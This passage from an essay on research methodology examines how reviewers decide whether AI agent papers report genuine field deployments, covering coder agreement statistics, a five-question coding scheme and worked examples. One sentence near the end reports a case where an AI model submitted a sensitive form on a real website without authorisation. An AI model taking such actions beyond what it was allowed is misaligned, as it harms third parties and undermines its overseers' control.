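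Matching totals don't show that the coders agree on individual papers either. Both would report that six of the 100 papers describe a deployment, despite disagreeing on eight of the papers. After discussing those eight, they could settle on any total from two to ten.

Percent agreement can be high even when one coder reads none of the papers. If one coder finds four deployments among 100 papers and the other marks every paper "not deployed", they agree on 96% of the papers, but kappa is zero.

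When a category is rare, a single paper can change kappa a lot. If the coders in the example had agreed to code one of the eight disputed papers as deployed, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.42. Reviewers should therefore publish the four counts in the table as well as kappa, so that readers can see how many papers the result depends on.

### What recent reviews report

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on checking whether agents and other autonomous systems behave acceptably. Two people independently assigned each paper to one of five main concerns, such as safety or regulation. They agreed on 226 papers (86.3%), with a kappa of 0.812.

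That is a good result, but agreement was weaker for the rarest concern, whether a system keeps behaving acceptably over time. One coder put 14 papers in this category and the other put 10. The published list of disagreements implies that both chose it for nine papers and only one did for another six, so they agreed on 60% of the papers that either had placed there. The same calculation gives 83% for the most common category. Kappa for the rare category alone, treated as a yes-or-no question, is about 0.74.

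One of the coders also re-coded 85 papers about a week later and gave the same answer for 73 of them (86%). This coder disagreed with their own earlier answers about as often as with a colleague's, though the sample deliberately included all 21 papers that had seemed uncertain the first time.

*Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (Pang, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 papers on language models from CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. It measured agreement between coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle more than two coders and missing codes. Alpha was 0.866 for the type of contribution a paper made and 0.773 for the role the language model played. For the limitations that authors acknowledged, alpha was 0.633 with an initial set of 29 detailed codes and 0.887 with broader categories, which are easier to agree on but tell the reader less.

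Wang and colleagues also found that coders agreed more on what they could see than on what they had to interpret. Kappa was 0.894 for a robot's physical form but averaged 0.684 (standard deviation 0.172) across the codes for study methods, which include field deployments. Wang and colleagues don't report a separate kappa for field deployments, so agreement on that code could have been much higher or lower than the average.

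| Review | What coders classified | Agreement | Papers coded by more than one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neubauer and colleagues | Evidence type and readiness for use | Not measured | None |
| Ma and colleagues | How researchers evaluated a system | Alpha 0.69 | 2 of 39 |
| Wang and colleagues | Study methods, including field deployment | Average kappa 0.684 | Two main coders |
| Mirto and colleagues | A paper's main concern | Kappa 0.812 | All 262 |
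| Pang and colleagues | Role of the language model | Alpha 0.773 | Four trial rounds of 10 papers |

None of these figures measures agreement on deployment alone. The 0.812 from Mirto and colleagues is not evidence that coders would agree on who counts as an end-user, because their coders never had to decide that.

Many papers on agents report no agreement statistic corrected for chance. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents, most of which needed people or programs to judge agents' work. He reports that 26, or 47%, gave no such statistic. His breakdown lists another five that gave only a raw percentage of agreement, so the total should apparently be 31, or 56%. Neither percentage is an estimate for the whole field, because five of the 55 papers involved no rating and Caban chose the papers to illustrate different failings.

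The review of agent evaluation by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues is one of the five that report a raw percentage. Two reviewers agreed on 85% of screening decisions. That figure is hard to interpret without the underlying counts, since kappa would be 0.70 if each reviewer had accepted half of the papers and 0.17 if each had accepted one in ten.

Caban also measured the reliability of his own survey, using himself and three language models as coders. They agreed well on which agreement statistic a paper reported (alpha = 0.834), but much less on whether that statistic suited the paper's design (alpha = 0.536). Krippendorff's usual guidance is to require an alpha of at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones, so the second result is too low for either. The coders could find the reported statistic in the paper, but they had to judge whether it was suitable. Coders of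 agent evaluations can likewise look up how many weeks people used an agent, but have to judge whether the study was a field deployment.

### How reviewers can make coding more consistent

Written boundary rules help most where coders disagree. In the review by Mirto and colleagues, 12 of the 36 disagreements were about whether a paper mainly concerned an agent's behaviour or its safety. Their codebook already had a rule for that boundary, so a written rule doesn't prevent every dispute, but counting disagreements shows which rule needs work. Wang and colleagues met to refine their definitions after a first round of coding, and agreement improved substantially in the second. For field deployment, the difficult cases are likely to be pilots, trials with volunteers and analyses of old records.

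A trial round exposes these problems before coders go through the whole collection. Pang and colleagues held four, each with ten randomly chosen papers, and revised the codebook after every round. Random selection can miss rare categories, however. Ten papers drawn at random from Neubauer and colleagues' 66 would have had about an even chance of including no pilots. Ma and colleagues used only two trial papers before dividing the other 37 among six coders. Two papers drawn at random would have had a 90% chance of including neither of the collection's two real-world deployments. Reviewers who care about deployment should therefore deliberately include some likely deployments in the trial round.

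Two coders should then read every paper independently, or at least every paper that might describe a deployment, which is manageable with 66 papers. To save time, one person could flag all the possible deployments, and a second could code those and a random sample of the rest without seeing the first person's answers. The sample is necessary because the first coder may have missed some deployments. Reviewers should calculate agreement before the coders discuss their differences, because it will look much better afterwards.

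Even two careful coders will disagree on some papers, and a review can show how much those disagreements affect its results. Mirto and colleagues recalculated their totals using the second coder's labels, and again using the labels agreed after discussion. The order of the largest and smallest categories did not change. Reporting this is more useful to a reader than reporting kappa alone. A review of deployments could similarly give a range, such as "between four and seven papers, depending on the coder".

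A language model could serve as an inexpensive extra coder, but its answers need checking. Caban prompted his three models to quote the sentence that supported each answer. For the questions he checked, 8% to 10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper being coded. A text search can catch these, but a model can also quote a paper accurately and still assign the wrong code.

When reviewers publish how they coded each paper, readers can correct mistakes and apply a different rule. Neubauer and colleagues released a spreadsheet covering all 66 studies, and Pang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also published their data. A reader who doesn't accept pilots as field evidence can quickly remove them from the heating review. But readers can only work with what the coders recorded, and they could not learn from a single column headed "field deployment" who used the system or why.

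It is better for coders to record separately how people came to the system, whether researchers paid them, whose task they did, how long they used the system and whether anyone used it outside the study. Coders can usually copy these facts from the methods section, and Caban's results suggest they will agree more often on items found there. The reviewer can then use a written rule to assign a label based on these facts, and readers who prefer another rule can apply it without going back to the papers.

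## Sorting borderline papers step by step

After noting how people came to an agent, whose tasks they did and how long they used it, a coder still has to turn those facts into a label. The five questions below are one proposed way to do that. They are not an accepted standard, and nobody has measured how well coders agree when they use them.

### Five questions and two rules

| Question | "Yes" for the refund agent | "No" for the refund agent |
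|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the system run in its intended setting? | It ran on the shop's website | It ran on a copy of the website built for a test |
| 2. Did people come for their own purposes? | A customer wanted money back for a cracked kettle | A volunteer had a card with an invented request |
| 3. Did the results take effect? | The shop paid or refused the refund | Nobody gained or lost any money |
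| 4. Would the use have continued without the study? | The shop ran the agent anyway, and researchers analysed the logs | A university team supplied the agent and removed it after six weeks |
| 5. Do the reported outcomes come from that use? | The success rate comes from customers' conversations | The success rate comes from replaying old requests |

Coders answer each of the five questions with "yes", "no" or "not reported" and copy out the passage that supports the answer. They choose a label only after answering all five. Both "yes" and "no" need evidence, so if the paper has none either way, the answer is "not reported".

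Coders should answer the first four questions for one group of people at a time. If they mix a shop's customers with its paid testers, they can answer yes to all five questions even when neither group alone would get five yeses. They should answer the fifth question separately for each result.

The questions about people's purposes and about continued use can have different answers, as when volunteers bring genuine refund claims to an agent that a university team will soon take away. The question about continued use is the hardest to answer because it concerns something that didn't happen. Coders can check whether anyone used the agent outside the study, who arranged access, whether access ended with the study, and what the agent's owner planned to do next.

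Reviewers can use a strict or a lenient rule to turn the answers into a label. Under the strict rule, a study counts as a field evaluation only if all five answers are "yes". A single "no" rules it out. If no answer is "no" but at least one is "not reported", the label is "unclear".

Under the lenient rule, a study counts unless the answer to either of the first two questions is "no". It can count even if researchers arranged the use or the paper measured nothing, and missing details are not treated as a "no".

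The strict rule is demanding, but Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of a customer-support assistant meets it, because staff used the assistant in their ordinary work with real customers and the results come from that work.

### Commercial agents and recruited people

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people in the United States try two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. They picked 13 from 841 people who answered a screening questionnaire advertised on social media, and recruited the other 18 through Prolific. Each participant received $25 for a one-hour video call and had 20 minutes for each of two assigned tasks. The three possible tasks were to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute talk and decide how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

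Both agents were open to the public, and people used them on their own computers, so the answer on setting is "yes". The answer on purposes is "no", because participants did the tasks only because the study required them. They could choose the destination of the holiday or the topic of the talk, which the researchers hoped would make them care about the result, but seven of them did the same task twice, once with each agent. Shome and colleagues don't mention whether anyone later took the trip or gave the talk, so the third answer is "not reported". The use would not have continued without the study, since none of the participants had used an AI agent before and the researchers gave them access through temporary links. The reported outcomes come from these sessions.

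Both rules exclude the study because the researchers assigned the tasks. Shome and colleagues say it examines "commercially deployed LLM-powered AI agents with real users", and call the participants "end-users" in the abstract. The agents were deployed, but the paper has no data on Operator's customers, so a coder who answered the first four questions about those customers would have to answer "no" to the fifth.

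The difference matters for the paper's usability scores, which run from 0 to 100. Operator scored 88.8 for holiday planning and Manus 78.0, but for slides Manus scored 90.6 and Operator only 69.8. If customers planned holidays and made slides equally often, Manus would come out ahead on average, by 84.3 to 79.3. If they planned three holidays for every set of slides, Operator would lead by about 84 to 81. Only customers' own use can show which mix is closer to the truth. (With 10 to 13 people behind each of these scores, the gaps are also uncertain.)

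The study is still useful because an interviewer could ask participants what they thought was happening when Operator froze, whereas a usage log might show only a long pause. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many people didn't realise anything had gone wrong.

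### Five students and a daily list of papers

PaperFlow (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a recommendation system than to an agent, but it raises the same problem. It uses a language model to build a profile of a researcher's interests, recommends 20 new papers a day and updates the profile based on what the researcher reads. The paper evaluates the system mainly on 24 simulated researchers over 50 days, which gives 1,200 daily lists.

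They also ran a "real-user pilot study" with five graduate students in computer science. Each student went through five to seven daily lists, for a total of 29 across all students. The students marked 47% of PaperFlow's recommendations as worth reading, compared with 38% for a version that never updated their profiles and 26% for an ordinary daily email of new papers. They opened a paper, inspected it in detail or asked for a summary report for 34% of PaperFlow's recommendations, compared with 27% and 18% for the other two systems, respectively. Average satisfaction was 4.0 out of 5 for PaperFlow, compared with 3.5 and 2.8. Wang and colleagues don't describe the order in which students saw the different lists or whether they knew which system had produced them, so some of these differences could reflect what the students expected.

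The students judged papers against their own research interests and opened some of them, so the answers on purposes and effects are "yes", although opening a paper is a modest effect. The setting is "not reported" because the paper doesn't specify whether the students received each list during a normal working day or went through the lists in arranged sessions. The answer on continued use is "no" because the study determined how many lists each student saw, and the paper leaves deployment studies to future work. The questionnaire asked students whether they would be willing to keep using PaperFlow, but the published results don't include their answers.

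Under the strict rule, the pilot is not a field evaluation. Wang and colleagues offer it only as a sanity check, writing that it is "not intended as a statistically powered deployment evaluation".

The lenient rule still counts the pilot, partly because the paper doesn't report where the students used PaperFlow. If the paper had mentioned a laboratory, the first answer would have been "no" and the rule would have excluded the pilot. I think this is the lenient rule's worst feature, because a study can qualify by omitting a detail that would disqualify it. Reviewers who use the rule should at least mark the studies whose inclusion depends on a "not reported" answer.

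A reviewer who counts PaperFlow's pilot still shouldn't apply the label to the whole paper, because the headline score of 55.31, against 46.30 for the best rival, comes from the simulated researchers.

### Two reviewers at a research centre

A centre at the University of Illinois Chicago must document the later achievements of early-career scientists it has supported. Staff estimate that assembling one scientist's record by hand takes 15 hours. Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues built an agent to produce a first draft, described in *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026). The agent searches research databases and the web for grants, jobs, news coverage and benefits to patients or the public, and writes a one-sentence summary of each benefit.

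Two reviewers checked the agent's work on ten scientists. They accepted, edited or rejected each of 507 findings, and both kept 414 (81.7%), nearly always without edits. Each reviewer spent a median of 14 minutes per scientist.

The classification depends on who reviewed the drafts. Arvan and colleagues describe the reviewers as two evaluation staff responsible for the centre's impact reporting. They needed the records whether or not anyone studied the agent, so they took part for their own purposes. If the researchers had hired outside experts to grade the drafts, nobody in the study would have needed the records, and it would have been a test with expert graders.

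The paper doesn't make clear whether the two reviewers are among its eight authors, all of whom are at the same university. If they are, that wouldn't change why the staff needed the records, but the reviewers' opinions would deserve less weight, because people who helped build an agent may be generous to it. The AAAI's 2018 rule against counting a system's creators as its end-users guarded against the same problem. Both reviewers said they would use all ten drafts, and they rated the drafts' usefulness at 4.8 out of 5 on average. Their decisions about individual findings are somewhat better protected from this bias, because they had to open each finding's source before deciding.

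The agent ran within the centre's normal reporting process, and the findings that staff keep go into the centre's records, so the answers on setting and effects are "yes". Continued use is "not reported". The paper refers to a "planned deployment", which suggests that routine use had not begun. The agent drafted each record once, and both staff members reviewed every scientist separately, which suits a study better than routine work in a busy office. But the centre wants to refresh the records every reporting cycle and may well have kept the agent. The study is therefore "unclear" under the strict rule but counts under the lenient one. A sentence on whether the centre still uses the agent would probably settle the classification.

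The headline figure of 81.7% also depends on the study's use of two reviewers, because a finding counted as usable only if both kept it. One reviewer kept 89.9% of findings and the other kept 85.6%. If the centre had one person review each scientist, as it might in routine use, the figure would probably be closer to these two than to 81.7%.

Only some of the paper's results come from the staff's reviews. The 15 hours is an estimate, and the 14 minutes doesn't include looking for achievements that the agent missed, so the time saved is less certain than it looks. In a separate test, the researchers compared the agent with people searching for scientists' profile pages. For five of the scientists, the agent and a person working without AI each found 82% of the known pages. For the other five, the agent found 76% and a person using an AI chatbot found 85%. The researchers set up these searches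 to test the agent, so a reviewer should answer "no" to the fifth question for these results, even after answering "yes" for the 81.7%.

### A public platform from 2023

*OpenAgents* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example of researchers opening agents to the public. Their website had three agents. One analysed data files, another used more than 200 tools for tasks such as shopping and checking the weather, and the third browsed the web. Visitors didn't need to know how to program.

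The first four answers are "yes". The website was the intended setting, and Xie and colleagues describe people using it for their own needs. The agents worked on users' files and on live websites, so their actions could have consequences. Anyone could use the site without joining a study. Coders should answer for the period a paper describes, so it doesn't matter whether the site is still running.

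The fifth answer is "no". The platform recorded conversations and feedback for later evaluation, but the main text gives no number of users and no success rate. It does include lessons from running the site: servers that the agents relied on could crash, users sometimes stopped an agent halfway through an answer, and pop-up tests and advertisements changed the pages an agent was trying to read. These were useful warnings in 2023, when many tests of web agents used fixed copies of websites, but they don't show how often the agents failed.

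Xie and colleagues also explain why failures on a live site are hard to count. If a user can't download a file the agent made, the cause may be a missing website feature rather than a mistake by the agent. Someone would have to examine each failure before calculating a success rate.

So the paper documents a field deployment without evaluating the agents in it. It counts under the lenient rule but not the strict one. In a review with a single column for "field deployment", the paper would look the same as the study of customer-support staff, which did measure results.

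### Tests without ordinary end-users

Some evaluations use real work but have no end-users. Epoch AI, for example, has been testing whether AI models could do its employees' jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise a first round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch's staff do such tasks regularly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say they held the models to the same standards as people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

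In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models again, including newer versions of those two. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

"Real work" in the title describes where the tasks came from. Epoch gave the models these tasks to grade the models, and it didn't need six versions of the same chart, so both rules exclude the test. If an Epoch researcher asked a model for a chart she needed and then published it, that would count as use, and a study of many such requests could be a field evaluation. The results would be harder to grade, though, because each request would be different and only one model would have attempted it.

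A test can also have real effects on people who are neither users nor participants. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports a case where its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

### Where the strict and lenient rules disagree

| Study | Intended setting? | Own purposes? | Results took effect? | Use without the study? | Outcomes from that use? | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
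|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-support assistant (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Counts | Counts |
| Operator and Manus (Shome and colleagues) | Yes | No | Not reported | No | Yes | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| PaperFlow's pilot (Wang and colleagues) | Not reported | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Doesn't count | **Counts** |
| Impact summaries, staff review (Arvan and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Unclear | **Counts** |
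| OpenAgents (Xie and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Doesn't count | **Counts** |
| Epoch AI's work tasks (Hong) | No | No | No | No | No | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Leaving aside the customer-support study, the lenient rule counts three of the five and the strict rule counts none for certain. These are deliberately awkward cases, so the gap would be smaller in an ordinary collection of papers. It could still matter a great deal where field evaluations are rare. Arvan and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.1% of papers in computational linguistics evaluate real-world impact. At that rate, a reviewer with 1,000 papers would expect to find one, so counting a single borderline paper could double the total.

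The choice of rule depends on what the reviewer wants to know. The lenient rule, which includes OpenAgents, suits a reviewer looking for any experience of agents on people's own tasks. A buyer who wants to know how often an agent succeeds for its customers needs the strict rule, and OpenAgents doesn't report that figure. For most reviews I would report the strict total first, then the number of unclear papers, then what the lenient rule adds.

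The strict rule will often produce "unclear", because authors seldom explain what would have happened without their study. Reviewers can ask the authors, but if they get no answer, "unclear" is still more accurate than a guess.

### What a paper should report

Authors know nearly all of the answers already, and can supply them in a short paragraph. Readers need to know:

- which version of the agent people used, and between which dates
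- where it ran, and whether anyone used it outside the study or after it ended
- how people got access, how many the researchers invited and how many took part
- whether anyone received payment for taking part, or had helped to build the agent or write the paper
- who chose the tasks, and whether people would have had them anyway
- what happened to the agent's output, such as whether the shop paid the refunds
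- whether people knew about the study
- how long and how often each person used the agent
- whose use each main result comes from, and how many cases it covers
- any effects on other people, such as the owners of websites that the agent visited.

A company that doesn't want to publish exact user numbers can give a range, or state only that customers outside the study used the agent throughout, which is enough to answer the question about continued use. But if it doesn't say whose use the success rate comes from, the rate is almost impossible to interpret.

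The most important of these facts belong in the abstract, because many readers will read nothing else. Shome and colleagues report their recruitment and payments in full, but in an appendix. Their abstract could have included the sentence "We recruited 31 people who had never used an AI agent and assigned them two tasks each", which would have prevented most of the confusion about "end-users".

For the kettle shop, an abstract might read: "Customers have used the agent for their own refund requests since March. Employees checked a random sample of 400 conversations and found that the agent had made the correct decision in 91% of them." If the shop had tested the agent only with paid participants, it could write: "Twenty people recruited through Prolific made refund requests that we had written. No customer has used the agent yet."
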